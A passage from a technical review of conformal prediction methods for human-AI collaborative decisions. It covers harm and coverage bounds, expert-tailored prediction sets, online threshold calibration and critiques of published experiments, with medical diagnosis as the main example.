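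No experiment can verify this assumption, because nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the set. Interventional monotonicity is weaker and testable. It requires only that, for a given photograph and true diagnosis, the expert is at least as likely to be right with a shorter list that contains the truth as with a longer one. This allows some individual losses. Over 20 similar photographs, an expert using the shorter list might get five more right but miss two they would have got right with the longer one. Straitouri and colleagues checked this weaker assumption against participants' answers, but they had too few answers per image, so they pooled images of similar difficulty.

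Under the weaker assumption, harm has a lower and an upper bound:

P(right alone, truth missing) ≤ H ≤ P(right alone, truth missing) + P(wrong alone, truth in the set).

The extra term limits the harm among patients whose sets contain the truth. In the example, there are 920 such patients, and the doctor alone gets 70 of them wrong. With the sets, the doctor is expected to get at most 70 of them wrong, including any who are harmed. Average harm is therefore between 5% and 12%. Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap between the bounds is often large.

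Under the stronger assumption, conformal risk control keeps average harm below a chosen limit. The loss for a calibration case is 1 if the doctor was right when deciding alone and the set omits the true answer, and 0 otherwise. Lowering λ_S enlarges the sets, so it never increases this loss. The procedure can therefore use the same formula as for miscoverage to choose the highest λ_S that meets the limit. With 999 calibration cases and a harm limit of 2%, it allows at most 19 harmed calibration cases.

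This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. To get a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, a clinic could combine the exact binomial test with fixed sequence testing, going from the model's longest sets to its shortest. With δ = 0.1, this would allow 13 harmed cases among the 999 instead of 19.

Calibration is harder under the weaker assumption, because longer sets reduce the first term of the upper bound but increase the second. Straitouri and colleagues divide the harm limit between the two terms and calibrate each separately. One calibration gives the highest acceptable threshold λ_S and the other gives the lowest. Any threshold between them keeps harm within the limit on average. If the lowest is above the highest, no threshold qualifies.

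Neither version distinguishes between kinds of mistake. A patient whose melanoma the system hides counts the same as one whose eczema it hides.

### Meeting a coverage limit and a harm limit together

Under counterfactual monotonicity, the two limits are compatible. Harm can occur only where the set omits the truth, so it never exceeds miscoverage. A model limit of 2% therefore also keeps harm within 2%, without any answers from the doctor. A user who can tolerate more miscoverage than harm might limit miscoverage to 8% and harm to 4%, calibrate λ_S for each, and keep the lower value. The lower threshold satisfies both limits because it gives larger sets, and both losses fall as the sets grow.

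To guarantee both limits jointly with probability at least 1 − δ, the clinic can require a small p-value for each risk. As with threshold pairs, it does not have to divide δ between the two risks. With enough calibration cases, some setting always meets both limits, because the full list of diagnoses causes no misses and no harm, although it also gives the doctor no help. In the experiments of Straitouri and colleagues, the thresholds with the highest accuracy could exceed a harm limit of 1%.

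The two limits can conflict under interventional monotonicity. Let ε again be the doctor's error rate alone. If the sets omit the truth for at most a share α_M of patients, they can omit it for at most that share of patients whom the doctor gets wrong. The second term of the upper bound is then at least ε − α_M, so the clinic can certify a harm limit only if

ε ≤ α_M + harm limit.

If a doctor has an error rate of 10%, no threshold satisfies this condition with a model limit of 5% and a harm limit of 2%. The true harm may well be below 2%, but the doctor's solo answers are not enough to establish this. In the extreme case, the model's set lists every diagnosis. This causes no harm because the doctor is working alone, yet the upper bound is still 10%, the doctor's error rate.

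Solo answers do yield a bound on the final error rate under the weaker assumption. The doctor's errors with the sets consist of all the misses plus, at most, the covered cases that the doctor would have got wrong alone. Therefore

P(final answer wrong) ≤ P(doctor wrong alone or truth missing).

In the example, the bound is 80 + 70 = 150 patients, or 15%. The calibration data show both events, so the clinic can test a limit on the doctor's final errors with the usual binomial p-value. Together with a test of miscoverage, this gives a dual guarantee when the doctor always decides. But the bound can never be lower than the doctor's own error rate. The clinic can use it to certify that the system does limited damage, but showing that the doctor improves would require answers that doctors gave while using the sets.

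All of these results depend on the strict rule. If the doctor proposes diagnoses first, the system can limit harm more directly by limiting how often the model removes a correct one.

### Sets that suit the doctor better

Conformal sets contain the labels that the classifier scores highest. De Toni and colleagues show that an expert can sometimes choose more accurately from a different set of labels. In their example, a photograph has three possible labels, A, B and C, with true probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the true label is A, the expert picks each of the three equally often. When it is B or C, the expert picks the correct label 60% of the time and A the other 40%, and so never confuses B with C.

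A classifier that knows the true probabilities adds labels to its set in the order A, B, C. The next table compares the sets it can produce with the set {B, C}, using the choice model to calculate accuracy. The last column is the probability that the expert would be right without the set and the set omits the true label.

| Set | Coverage | Expert's accuracy | Right alone, truth missing |
|---|---|---|---|
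| A | 40% | 40% | 36% |
| A, B | 75% | 41% | 15% |
| A, B, C | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| B, C | 60% | 60% | 13% |

The best set leaves out A, the most probable label. The expert is then wrong in the 40% of cases where A is the true label, but always right when the true label is B or C. The set's accuracy equals its coverage, which is the highest accuracy the strict rule allows. The full list has far higher coverage but lower accuracy, so coverage is a poor guide to how well an expert will do.

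The best set would also exceed most harm limits, since it excludes the true diagnosis for 13% of patients whom the expert would have got right. If A were melanoma, a hospital would probably not accept a set that excludes it because doctors find it hard to recognise.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is computationally hard when there are many labels, by translating a known network problem into this one. In the cases they construct, each label is a point in a network, and two labels are connected if the expert never confuses them. The best set is then the largest group in which every label is connected to every other. No known algorithm finds such a group efficiently in general, and the proof shows that even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best accuracy is hard.

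They propose a greedy algorithm instead. For each number k, it takes the classifier's k highest-ranked labels and adds them to an empty set one at a time, each time choosing the label that makes the expert's predicted accuracy highest. It keeps the best set from any stage. The round for each k ends with all k labels, which form the conformal set of that size. The result therefore never has lower predicted accuracy than a conformal set that uses the same ranking.

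With simulated experts, the greedy algorithm did as well as trying every possible set. On the noisiest images of ImageNet16H, a collection of distorted photographs in 16 categories, the expert alone was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 86.0% with the best conformal sets and 87.4% with the greedy sets. In one artificial task, the conformal sets contained the true label 63.7% of the time and gave the expert an accuracy of 34.0%, while the greedy sets contained it only 50.2% of the time but gave an accuracy of 36.4%. The greedy sets avoided including both the true label and the label the expert most often mistook for it.

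These comparisons favour the greedy algorithm because it had access to the exact choice model that generated the simulated answers. The algorithm also has no model limit. A clinic could measure the miscoverage of greedy sets on fresh cases, but it would have no threshold to lower if the rate was too high.

### Several experts

If several doctors choose from the same set and vote, the final answer still comes from that set, so overall accuracy cannot exceed coverage. Extra doctors can prevent errors only when the set contains the truth. In the earlier example with 92% coverage, a doctor who picked the truth from three quarters of the sets that contained it was right about 69% of patients. If three such doctors err independently, at least two are right in 84% of covered cases, which raises overall accuracy to about 78%. If the three always make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 69%.

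Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, derive a lower bound on the accuracy of such a group. From each expert's confusion matrix, they calculate how strongly the expert's answer supports the true label over the others in the set, as a number c between 0 and 1. For independent experts, the bound is

accuracy ≥ (1 − α_M) · P(product of the experts' odds c/(1 − c) exceeds 1).

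The first factor comes from conformal calibration. The second depends on the confusion matrices, the choice model and the independence of the experts. Paat and Shen concede that experts may influence one another. Even doctors who never talk to each other are likely to make the same errors when they look at the same blurred photograph.

When α_M = 0 and the sets strengthen the experts' combined odds enough, the set-based bound is higher than an earlier bound for experts who choose from all labels. This comparison does not cover sets with α_M > 0, and conformal calibration can guarantee complete coverage (α_M = 0) only by including every label in the set.

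The method also selects which experts should answer each case. Every expert first answers without seeing the set. The algorithm then finds the label in the set that these answers support most, and keeps the experts whose answers support it with c above one half. It excludes any expert whose first answer is outside the set. The remaining experts choose again from the set, and their majority vote is the final decision.

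On CIFAR-10H with five simulated experts, this procedure classified 98.5% of images correctly with one classifier, compared with 97.7% for the single-expert method and 95.2% for one expert alone. Paat and Shen set the model limit to 0.1% and used 1,000 calibration cases, so the threshold is the largest calibration score. Average miscoverage is then about 0.1%, so nearly all of the 1.5% of errors must come from wrong choices within the sets, and better conformal calibration could hardly reduce them.

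### Guidance that covers the findings but not the decision

A set can also determine what a written explanation covers. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) presents ConfGuide, a system for reading chest X-rays. An X-ray can show several of 14 findings at once, such as fluid around the lungs or a fracture. A classifier scores each finding, and conformal risk control determines which ones to flag. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then writes short arguments for and against each flagged finding. The doctor makes the final decision but cannot review findings the system has marked as absent.

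The loss is the share of an X-ray's true findings that the flagged set omits, so the guarantee limits the average share missing from the guidance. Banerjee and colleagues set this limit at 45%, which is high for a medical system. A limit of 10% to 15% would have required flagging 11 to 12 of the 14 findings on average, compared with about seven at 45%. They chose the limit after inspecting the risk curve on their 202 calibration images, but the guarantee assumes the limit is fixed in advance. The average loss on 500 test images was 43.1%, so choosing the limit late seems to have done little harm.

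Two vision-language models stood in for the doctor. The test images contained 1,392 true findings, and the flagged sets included 65.0% of them, or about 905. After reading the guidance, the first simulated doctor kept 59.4% of the 1,392, or about 827. It rejected about 78 true findings that the guidance covered, along with roughly 1,700 false alarms. The second simulated doctor kept 60.6% of the true findings.

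Guidance and decisions differed much more for collapsed lungs. The sets flagged eight of the nine cases, but both simulated doctors rejected all eight. The limit on missing findings held on average in these tests, but it did not prevent these errors because it covers only the guidance. Banerjee and colleagues also ran a small study with two clinicians, who made 15 decisions each, and acknowledge that reliable conclusions need a much larger one.

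A bound on the final decision would require calibration cases in which doctors had read the guidance, and a rare finding would require a large sample. To certify that doctors miss at most 5% of collapsed lungs, with δ = 0.1, a clinic would again need at least 45 collapsed-lung cases with no misses. At the rate in the test images, it would have to collect about 2,500 X-rays to find 45.

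## Bounds when the expert proposes an answer first

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for systems in which the doctor first proposes a set of diagnoses, and the model then removes some and adds others to produce the system's output.

### Two limits on the model's revisions

Let H(X) be the doctor's proposal for photograph X, and C(X) the revised set. The user chooses two limits, ε and γ, and requires

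P(Y not in C(X) | Y in H(X)) ≤ ε,

P(Y not in C(X) | Y not in H(X)) ≤ γ.

The first probability is the drop rate, or how often the model removes a true diagnosis that the doctor proposed. The second is the non-recovery rate, or how often the model fails to add a true diagnosis that the doctor missed. The paper writes δ for the second limit, but δ already stands for the failure probability. The paper also uses "counterfactual harm" for the drop rate, which concerns the labels in the set, while Straitouri and colleagues use the term for wrong final answers.

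A set that lists every diagnosis meets both limits, so the aim is to meet them with the smallest sets on average. Noorani and colleagues prove that the best rule needs only two thresholds. If p(y | x) is the true probability of diagnosis y for photograph x, the rule is to

keep a proposed label if 1 − p(y | x) ≤ b,

add any other label if 1 − p(y | x) ≤ a.

In practice, the classifier's estimates replace the true probabilities. If b = 0.95 and a = 0.70, the model keeps a label the doctor proposed if its estimated probability is at least 0.05, and adds any other label whose estimate is at least 0.30. For the blurred photograph, the estimates are 0.46 for melanoma, 0.31 for a benign mole, 0.19 for psoriasis and 0.04 for eczema. If the doctor proposes a benign mole and eczema, the model keeps the mole, removes eczema and adds melanoma.

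The two limits depend on whether the doctor's proposal contains the true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the patient arrives. The rule works without this information because it checks each candidate label separately, and the doctor's proposal is known. For example, the model compares melanoma with b if the doctor proposed it and with a if not. The true diagnosis is therefore always compared with the right threshold, whichever label it is. Calibration with a separate threshold for each class works for the same reason.

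The proof of optimality compares the two effects of including a label, which adds one to the size of the set and p(y | x) to the probability that the set contains the truth. The added probability counts towards the first limit if the doctor proposed the label and towards the second if not. If the limits have weights w₁ and w₂ (their Lagrange multipliers), a proposed label is worth including when w₁ · p(y | x) ≥ 1, and any other label when w₂ · p(y | x) ≥ 1. So b = 1 − 1/w₁ and a = 1 − 1/w₂. The thresholds in the example correspond to weights of 20 and about 3.3.

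This theorem assumes that the proposal is a function of the photograph alone. If that were true and the classifier's probabilities were exact, the doctor could not make the sets smaller, because a single threshold on p(y | x) already gives the smallest sets for any overall coverage. Any reduction in size must come from information that the classifier lacks or uses badly, such as what the doctor learned by examining the patient. The best score would then be based on p(y | x, H), the probability given both the photograph and the proposal. A classifier that ignores the proposal may produce larger sets than necessary, but calibration still enforces both limits.

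### Calibrating each group separately

The clinic needs calibration cases that record both the doctor's proposal and the true diagnosis. It computes the nonconformity score of the true diagnosis in each case, then splits the cases into a group of n₁ in which the proposal contained the true diagnosis and a group of n₂ in which it did not. The threshold b is the ⌈(n₁ + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score in the first group, and a is the ⌈(n₂ + 1)(1 − γ)⌉-th smallest score in the second.

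This is split conformal prediction inside each group. If all the cases, including the doctor's proposals, are exchangeable with the new one, then a new case in which the doctor's proposal includes the true answer is exchangeable with the n₁ earlier cases of that kind. The same holds for the cases the doctor misses. The drop rate is therefore at most ε and the non-recovery rate at most γ, for any classifier and any doctor. If no scores tie, the rates are also above ε − 1/(n₁ + 1) and γ − 1/(n₂ + 1), respectively.

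Suppose that the clinic has 1,000 calibration cases, that the doctor's proposal contains the truth in 800 of them, and that ε = 5% and γ = 30%. Then b is the 761st smallest of 800 scores, and a is the 141st smallest of 200. On the calibration cases, the model would drop 39 true diagnoses and fail to recover 59. (The paper's tables of results list the required recovery rate, so an entry of 0.70 there means γ = 30%.)

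These two limits cannot conflict because changing b affects only cases in which the doctor's proposal includes the correct answer, and changing a affects only the others. But when the model defers cases to the doctor, changing λ_D affects both risks, and some doctors cannot meet the human limit at any setting.

The second threshold can be hard to calibrate when the doctor is good, because few cases remain in which the doctor missed the true diagnosis. A limit of γ = 30% requires at least 3 such cases, and γ = 5% requires at least 19. With fewer cases, the model has to add every diagnosis that the doctor left out.

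Both guarantees hold on average over calibration sets. A clinic that wants both limits to hold with probability at least 1 − δ can use the exact binomial test in each group. Because it searches for the two thresholds separately, it should run each test at level δ/2. With δ = 0.1, the thresholds can drop up to 29 true diagnoses and leave up to 48 unrecovered in the calibration data, compared with up to 39 and 59 for the conformal thresholds.

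The model removes a proposed diagnosis when the classifier gives it a low probability, so the true diagnoses it drops are concentrated among patients for whom the doctor was right and the classifier was most wrong. The doctor's knowledge matters most in these cases, for example when the patient has described a recent change that the photograph does not show. A clinic could set ε = 0 so that the model only adds diagnoses, but the sets would then keep all the doctor's wrong suggestions.

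The same method works for numerical answers. A doctor might propose that a wound will heal in 10 to 14 days. Noorani and colleagues train the model to predict two ranges, and calibration widens or narrows each by a fixed amount. The final answer keeps the doctor's values that fall in the first range and adds the values in the second. If the calibrated ranges are 8 to 30 days for keeping and 16 to 24 days for adding, the final answer is "10 to 14 or 16 to 24 days". The final answer can therefore have a gap even though the doctor proposed a single interval.

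### Overall coverage and the doctor's own errors

Let h be the doctor's coverage, that is, the probability that the proposal contains the true diagnosis. Overall coverage follows from the two limits:

P(Y in C(X)) ≥ h(1 − ε) + (1 − h)(1 − γ).

If h = 80%, ε = 5% and γ = 30%, the bound is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%. Out of 1,000 patients, the doctor's proposal contains the truth for 800, and the model keeps it for at least 760 of them on average. The doctor misses the truth for the other 200, and the model recovers it for at least 140 of them.

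Both limits apply only to what the system does after the doctor has proposed a right or wrong answer. They don't bound the doctor's own error rate, 1 − h, so final coverage varies with the doctor even when ε and γ stay the same.

| Doctor's coverage | Guaranteed final coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5% | +32.5 points |
| 80% | 90.0% | +10 points |
| 93.3% | 93.3% | none |
| 98% | 94.5% | −3.5 points |

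The model makes the best doctor's sets worse. With large calibration groups and no ties, the two rates end up close to their limits, so this is an actual loss of coverage and does not merely reflect a cautious bound. The revisions raise coverage only if the model recovers more diagnoses than it drops, which requires

(1 − h)(1 − γ) > hε.

For a doctor with 98% coverage and γ = 30%, ε would have to be below about 1.4%. The clinic should therefore measure h before choosing the limits.

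At the other extreme, if a doctor proposed nothing, the model would have no true diagnosis to drop, and final coverage could be as low as 70%.

To bound the doctor's own errors, the clinic has to test a separate claim, P(Y not in H(X)) ≤ α_H. The calibration cases already show how often the doctor's proposal omitted the correct answer. With 200 omissions in 1,000 cases, a binomial test at δ = 0.1 certifies α_H = 22% but not 21%. No choice of threshold can lower this rate, because the doctor proposes an answer before the model does anything.

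If the doctor then picks the final diagnosis from the revised set, neither limit covers wrong choices from sets that contain the truth.

### Experts who adapt to the model

Offline calibration assumes that the doctor will keep making proposals in the same way. But a doctor who works with the model every day will probably learn what it is good at, and might then propose longer lists for the model to shorten, or stop listing diagnoses that the model usually adds anyway. Noorani and colleagues call this Human-to-AI Adaptation.

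Either habit changes which cases belong to which group. Suppose the model drops 40 of the 800 true diagnoses that the doctor proposes, which is exactly the 5% limit. The doctor then starts adding rare diagnoses to the list, which captures the true diagnosis for another 100 patients. The classifier gives many rare diagnoses a low probability, so the model drops 30 of these 100. The drop rate is now 70/900, or 7.8%, so the guarantee no longer holds. This need not leave any patient worse off, because with b above a the model keeps a proposed label more readily than it would have added the same label.

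The online version of the method keeps adjusting the thresholds. For each patient, the doctor makes a proposal and the model revises it, and then the clinic learns the true diagnosis. If the proposal contained the truth, only b changes:

b ← b + η(1{truth dropped} − ε).

If the proposal omitted the truth, only a changes:

a ← a + η(1{truth not recovered} − γ).

The step size η determines how fast the thresholds move. With η = 0.1 and ε = 5%, b rises by 0.095 when the model drops a diagnosis and falls by 0.005 when it keeps one. Raising b makes the model keep more labels. Nineteen kept diagnoses cancel one drop, so b is stable when the model drops one in 20.

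For scores between 0 and 1 and starting thresholds in the same range, Noorani and colleagues prove that after N₁ patients for whom the doctor had the truth,

|drops/N₁ − ε| ≤ (1 + η · max(ε, 1 − ε)) / (ηN₁).

With η = 0.1, the number of drops is always within about 11 of εN₁. When N₁ = 800, it is between 30 and 50, a drop rate of 3.75% to 6.25%. The same formula holds for the non-recovery rate, with γ in place of ε and the number of patients whose diagnosis the doctor missed in place of N₁. After 200 such patients, the non-recovery rate is between 25% and 35%.

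The proof starts by summing all the updates, which shows that the total change in b equals η times the difference between the number of drops and εN₁. This change is bounded because once b reaches 1, the model keeps every proposed label, so there are no drops and b decreases. If b falls below zero, the model removes every proposed label, and the resulting drops increase b. The difference between the number of drops and εN₁ is therefore bounded too.

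This argument doesn't use probability, so the guarantee has no failure probability δ. It holds for every sequence of patients and proposals, even if the doctor deliberately tried to make the system fail, so it also covers adaptation. A smaller step size weakens the guarantee. With η = 0.02, the number of drops could differ from εN₁ by about 51, which is too loose to be of much use after 800 patients. Larger steps give tighter control but make the sets swing between long and short.

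The guarantee also covers only the average over time. A useless procedure that kept every label for 19 of every 20 patients and removed them all for the other would have the same long-run drop rate of 5%. The method needs the true diagnosis soon after each case. In a skin clinic, a biopsy may take days, and many patients with harmless moles never have one.

### Several rounds of discussion

A doctor might also want to discuss a case with the model before deciding. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the online method to such conversations. In each round, the doctor proposes a set and writes a message, and the model replies with its own set and message. The doctor decides when to stop, and the clinic learns the true diagnosis afterwards.

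Offline calibration is not possible here, because the model's set in one round influences the doctor's proposal in the next. Conversations recorded with one pair of thresholds therefore do not show what the doctor would propose with another.

With several rounds, it is also less clear when the doctor counts as having had the right diagnosis. Noorani and colleagues let the user define this with a rule. The rule might apply when the doctor's current proposal contains the truth, when the last two proposals both contain it, or when any proposal so far has contained it. Suppose the true diagnosis is melanoma. The doctor proposes melanoma and a mole in the first round, then a mole and eczema in the second, and the model's second set omits melanoma. This omission is a violation only under the third version of the rule.

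Another rule determines when the model has to supply a diagnosis that the doctor lacks. In the experiments, it applies in the final round if the doctor's last proposal omits the true diagnosis. A conversation violates a rule if, in at least one round, the rule applies and the model's set omits the true diagnosis. Each conversation counts at most once per rule, however many rounds it has.

The model's set in each round consists of every label y whose score is at most

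b · R₁(y) + a · R₂(y).

Here R₁(y) is 1 if the first rule would apply with y as the true diagnosis, and 0 otherwise. R₂(y) is defined the same way for the second rule. The last round is not known in advance, so the model evaluates both rules as if the current round were the last. The thresholds stay fixed during a conversation. After it ends, they are updated as in the single-round method, except that both can change after the same case and neither can fall below zero.

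The theorem requires that whenever a rule turns out to have applied in some round, it also applied when the model treated that round as the last. All the rules described so far satisfy this condition. A rule that applies in every round if the doctor names the diagnosis at any point in the conversation does not, because in the first round the model has no access to what the doctor will propose in the third. The paper mentions that its rules can express this kind of dependence on the whole conversation, but the theorem covers such a rule only if it is limited to the last round or to proposals already made.

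If both thresholds start at zero, the share of conversations that violate the first rule after T conversations is at most

ε + (1 + η)/(ηT),

and the same holds for the second rule with γ. With η = 0.1, this allows 11 violations more than εT, so after 1,000 conversations and with ε = 5%, the share is at most 6.1%. The proof again uses the fact that a threshold of 1 or more prevents violations. It makes no assumption about the doctor, the patients or the language model that writes the messages.

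Unlike the single-round rates, these rates divide the violations by all conversations, including those in which the rule never applied. If the doctor's last proposal omits the truth in 20% of conversations, a limit of γ = 30% would hold even if the model recovered none of the missed diagnoses. To require that it recover 70% of them, the user would have to set γ at 0.3 × 20% = 6%. This conversion depends on the 20%, which can change as the doctor adapts. The expert's error rate on deferred cases differs from the joint probability of deferral and error in the same way.

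The algorithm controls only the model's sets, not the messages. A message could give reasons against melanoma while the set still includes it, and a doctor who followed the message would be misled without violating the guarantee. The theorem also doesn't bound the doctor's final errors.

### Estimating the risk of a proposed decision

Zhou, Orfanoudaki and Zhu (2026), in *Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment*, leave the expert's proposal as it is and estimate the probability that it is not the best choice. Their method, CREDO, applies to decisions that someone can write as an optimisation problem with an uncertain outcome. The expert proposes a decision z, and the method should return a number α(z) such that

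P(z is optimal) ≥ 1 − α(z).

Suppose a hospital planner proposes two extra clinic sessions for next week, and two is the best number whenever between 90 and 130 patients come. Outside that range, the planner should have scheduled either fewer sessions to save money or more to meet demand. The inverse feasible region of a decision is the set of outcomes for which it is optimal, which here is the range from 90 to 130. The probability that the plan is optimal is therefore the probability that the number of patients falls in this range.

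CREDO estimates that probability with a forecasting model that can draw several possible outcomes for the same week. Around each draw, it places the largest interval that still fits inside the region. With more than one uncertain quantity, the interval becomes a ball. Conformal calibration on n past weeks then gives a miscoverage level for that interval. If D is the distance from the draw to the nearest edge of the region, and S is the sum of the forecast errors over the past weeks, the level is

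(D + S) / ((n + 1)D),

or 1 if this is larger than 1. A draw outside the region also counts as 1. The risk estimate is the average over all the draws.

With 99 past weeks and an average error of 3 patients, S is 297. Four draws of 110, 118, 95 and 134 patients give levels of about 16%, 26%, 60% and 100%, so the estimated risk is about 50%. Counting the draws outside the region would give 25%. Each level is roughly the average error divided by D, which is Markov's bound on the chance of an error larger than D. Using several draws helps because a single forecast near the edge of the region could give an estimated risk of 100% even if the plan is quite likely to be optimal.

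The formula is so cautious because CREDO chooses the level after seeing which interval fits, whereas ordinary conformal prediction requires the user to fix the level beforehand. Zhou and colleagues instead build the interval from an e-value, a measure of evidence that remains valid, in a weaker sense, when the level is chosen after seeing the data. Their experiments, however, use the ordinary conformal radius, which gives tighter estimates but isn't covered by their theorem.

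According to the theorem, if past and new cases are exchangeable, the average risk estimate is at least as high as the true probability that the decision is not optimal, however poor the forecasting model is. The proof takes an indicator that equals 1 if the outcome falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and shows that the ratio of this indicator to the estimated level is at most 1 on average. It then replaces this average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, an approximation that it treats as exact.

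The result can fail without this assumption. Suppose that in half of all weeks, the model always forecasts 110 patients and is exactly right. In the other half, which are holiday weeks, it always forecasts 95, and 89 patients come. The average error is still 3, so CREDO puts the risk of the two-session plan at about 16% in ordinary weeks and 60% in holiday weeks, an average of 38%. But the plan is not the best one in any holiday week, so the true risk is 50%. The weeks can be independent draws from one population, so exchangeability holds. The estimate is too low because the exact forecasts in ordinary weeks reduce the average error, which the method also applies to holiday weeks.

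Zhou and colleagues argue that the approximation is good when the risk estimate varies little from case to case, which they expect if experts mostly propose near-optimal decisions. When the estimate varies more, they correct it by adding (1/m³ + 1/m²)/4, where m is the smallest value the estimate can take, and capping the result at 1. The added term exceeds 3 when m is below one half. Otherwise, the term and the estimate are each at least one half, so their sum is at least 1. The corrected risk is therefore always 100%, which is valid but uninformative for the planner.

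The guarantee also treats the decision as fixed, whereas an expert chooses it based on the case. If the planner proposes two sessions only in holiday weeks, CREDO estimates a risk of about 60% each time, although the plan is always wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a decision's risk estimate may no longer be valid if someone used the estimates to select that decision. They suggest using separate data to select and evaluate decisions.

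CREDO also measures only whether a decision is optimal. In a linear program, where costs and constraints are all linear, the calculation is fast because it needs only the corners of the set of allowed plans. Any other plan gets a risk of 100%. This would include a compromise between two corner plans, even if it cost only slightly more than the best plan in every outcome. Zhou and colleagues mention that one could count near-optimal decisions as acceptable, which would make the region larger.

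CREDO cannot estimate how often a particular planner is right, because its calibration data contain past outcomes but no past proposals. To estimate this, the hospital would have to compare the planner's earlier proposals with the plans that turned out to be best, and apply the binomial test to the number of wrong proposals.

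## Tests of the bounds on held-out data

Babbar checked both parts of the dual guarantee on repeated random splits of a data set, with real records and simulated experts. Other tests use answers that people had already given, or use a language model in place of the human expert.

### Records of extremists and four simulated experts

Babbar used a database of 2,226 people in the United States with a history of extremist activity between 1948 and 2018. The records had no labels suited to the task, so Babbar combined three recorded features into a scale from 0 to 7: how far the person's plot got, how severe the crime was and how many deaths were likely. Levels 5 to 7, the dangerous cases, are people who carried out an assault with a deadly weapon. Babbar dropped 20 records that lacked one of the three features, removed those features from the remaining records, and trained a small neural network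 with a deferral output on half of them, leaving about 1,100 for calibration and testing. The network inferred each label from the rest of the record, so the test did not involve forecasting what anyone would do later.

The four simulated experts gave the right label in 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% of dangerous cases. In all other cases they picked a label at random.

Both limits applied only to dangerous cases. The model limit was 5%, and the human limit was each expert's own error rate, which ranged from 5% to 30%. Babbar set δ to 0.1 and split the held-out records into calibration and test sets 1,000 times. For all four experts, the error rate on deferred dangerous cases exceeded its limit in fewer than 10% of the splits. Babbar also reports precise control of how often the prediction sets omitted the true label, whichever expert took the deferred cases.

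Babbar calibrated each risk separately at this level, so the chance that at least one limit fails could be as high as 20%. Calibrating each risk at 5% would have kept that chance at or below 10%.

Counting only dangerous cases also leaves out many of the experts' errors. Suppose the system defers 100 records, of which 80 are dangerous. The best expert gets about 4 of those 80 wrong. On the other 20, the expert picks one of eight labels at random and gets 17 or 18 wrong. The error rate on all deferred records is therefore about 22%, while the rate that Babbar limited, which covers only the dangerous records, is 5%.

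The choice of human limit makes the result hard to interpret. If the simulated errors in dangerous cases were assigned at random, as the description suggests, the expert's true error rate on deferred dangerous cases was the same at every deferral threshold λ_D. The human limit was set to that same rate, so every threshold met it, and choosing λ_D arbitrarily would have been just as safe.

In that case, however, sampling noise alone should have pushed the error rate on the test records above the limit in nearly half of the splits. Babbar found far fewer such splits, and lower error rates than random deferral would give. One possible reason is that all 1,000 splits drew on the same pool of records. If an expert happened to make few errors on the records with high deferral scores, that would have lowered the error rate in every split. Another is that splits in which the system deferred nothing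 may have counted as having no errors. Neither effect would lower the error rate on new records.

When the limits on human error were set far below the expert's error rate, the system deferred no cases to the expert. Babbar attributes this to the deferral policy, which learned from limited and noisy data, but if the expert's errors were spread randomly across cases, no policy could have met such limits.

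### Two weak points in the calibration

Babbar's upper bound on each risk uses a normal approximation. With n cases, an observed risk R̂ and an observed standard deviation σ̂, the bound for δ = 0.1 is

R̂ + 1.28 · σ̂/√n.

If the expert makes no errors on the deferred calibration cases, R̂ and σ̂ are both zero, so the bound is zero too. A single deferred case would then be enough to certify any human limit, provided the expert got it right.

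The next table shows how much this matters for a limit of 5%. The expert's true error rate is assumed to be just above 5%, so a valid procedure should pass the threshold at most 10% of the time.

| Deferred cases | Errors allowed, normal bound | Chance of wrongly passing | Errors allowed, exact test | Chance of wrongly passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 36% | cannot pass | 0% |
| 50 | 1 | 28% | 0 | 8% |
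| 100 | 2 | 12% | 1 | 4% |
| 200 | 6 | 12% | 5 | 6% |

The normal bound allows one more error than the exact test, but with so few errors that is enough to violate the guarantee. With 20 or 50 deferred cases, the chance of a wrong pass is about three times the guaranteed limit of 10%, and with 200 it is still about 12%. Babbar's test probably had between 20 and 200 dangerous deferred cases, because these were only part of a calibration set drawn from 1,100 records.

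The other weak point is the search for λ_D. In the printed algorithm, Babbar checks every threshold on a grid, keeps those whose bound is within the limit, and takes the lowest, which defers the most cases. This is safe when the risk can only fall as the threshold rises, because all unsafe thresholds then lie below all safe ones and the search fails only if the bound is wrong at the boundary. The expert's error rate on deferred cases can rise or fall as the threshold rises, so each unsafe threshold adds another chance for the search to fail.

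Suppose the grid has four thresholds, which defer the 20, 50, 100 and 200 highest-scoring dangerous cases, and the expert's error rate is again just above 5% at every threshold. With the normal bound, at least one of the four unsafe thresholds passes in 48% of calibration samples. The exact test reduces this to 13%, which is still above δ. Using the exact test and also dividing δ by four would reduce it to 10% or less.

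A second experiment, with the 90%-accurate expert, replaced the miss rate with a weighted risk:

0.1 × (rate of false alarms) + 0.9 × (rate of misses).

A false alarm is a set that includes a dangerous label for someone whose true label is not dangerous. Babbar reports that the weighted risk of misses and false alarms stayed controlled at a limit of 10%. But a useless system that lists all eight labels for everyone would also meet this limit, because it has a false alarm rate of 100% and no misses, which gives a weighted risk of exactly 10%. Larger sets reduce misses but add false alarms, so this risk is not monotone in λ_S either, and Babbar's search is no longer justified for either threshold. Learn then Test, which the thesis uses in the proof, would have handled both thresholds.

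### Deferral on two image collections

In 2022, Babbar and colleagues tested deferral on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10H. They limited the prediction sets' miscoverage to 10% but did not limit the expert's errors. For CIFAR-100, they simulated an expert who was right 70% of the time, close to the 69% average of 20 people in a control study. For CIFAR-10H, they drew each expert answer at random from the answers people had given for that image.

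CIFAR-10H has no human answers for the training images, so Babbar and colleagues trained another classifier to predict which images people would label correctly, and used its predictions to train the deferral rule. They used real human answers only in the evaluation.

The table gives averages over five trials. APS and RAPS are conformal scores that add up the probabilities of the most likely labels, and RAPS also penalises large sets. LAC uses each label's own probability. Set sizes at 20% deferral are for the images the classifier kept.

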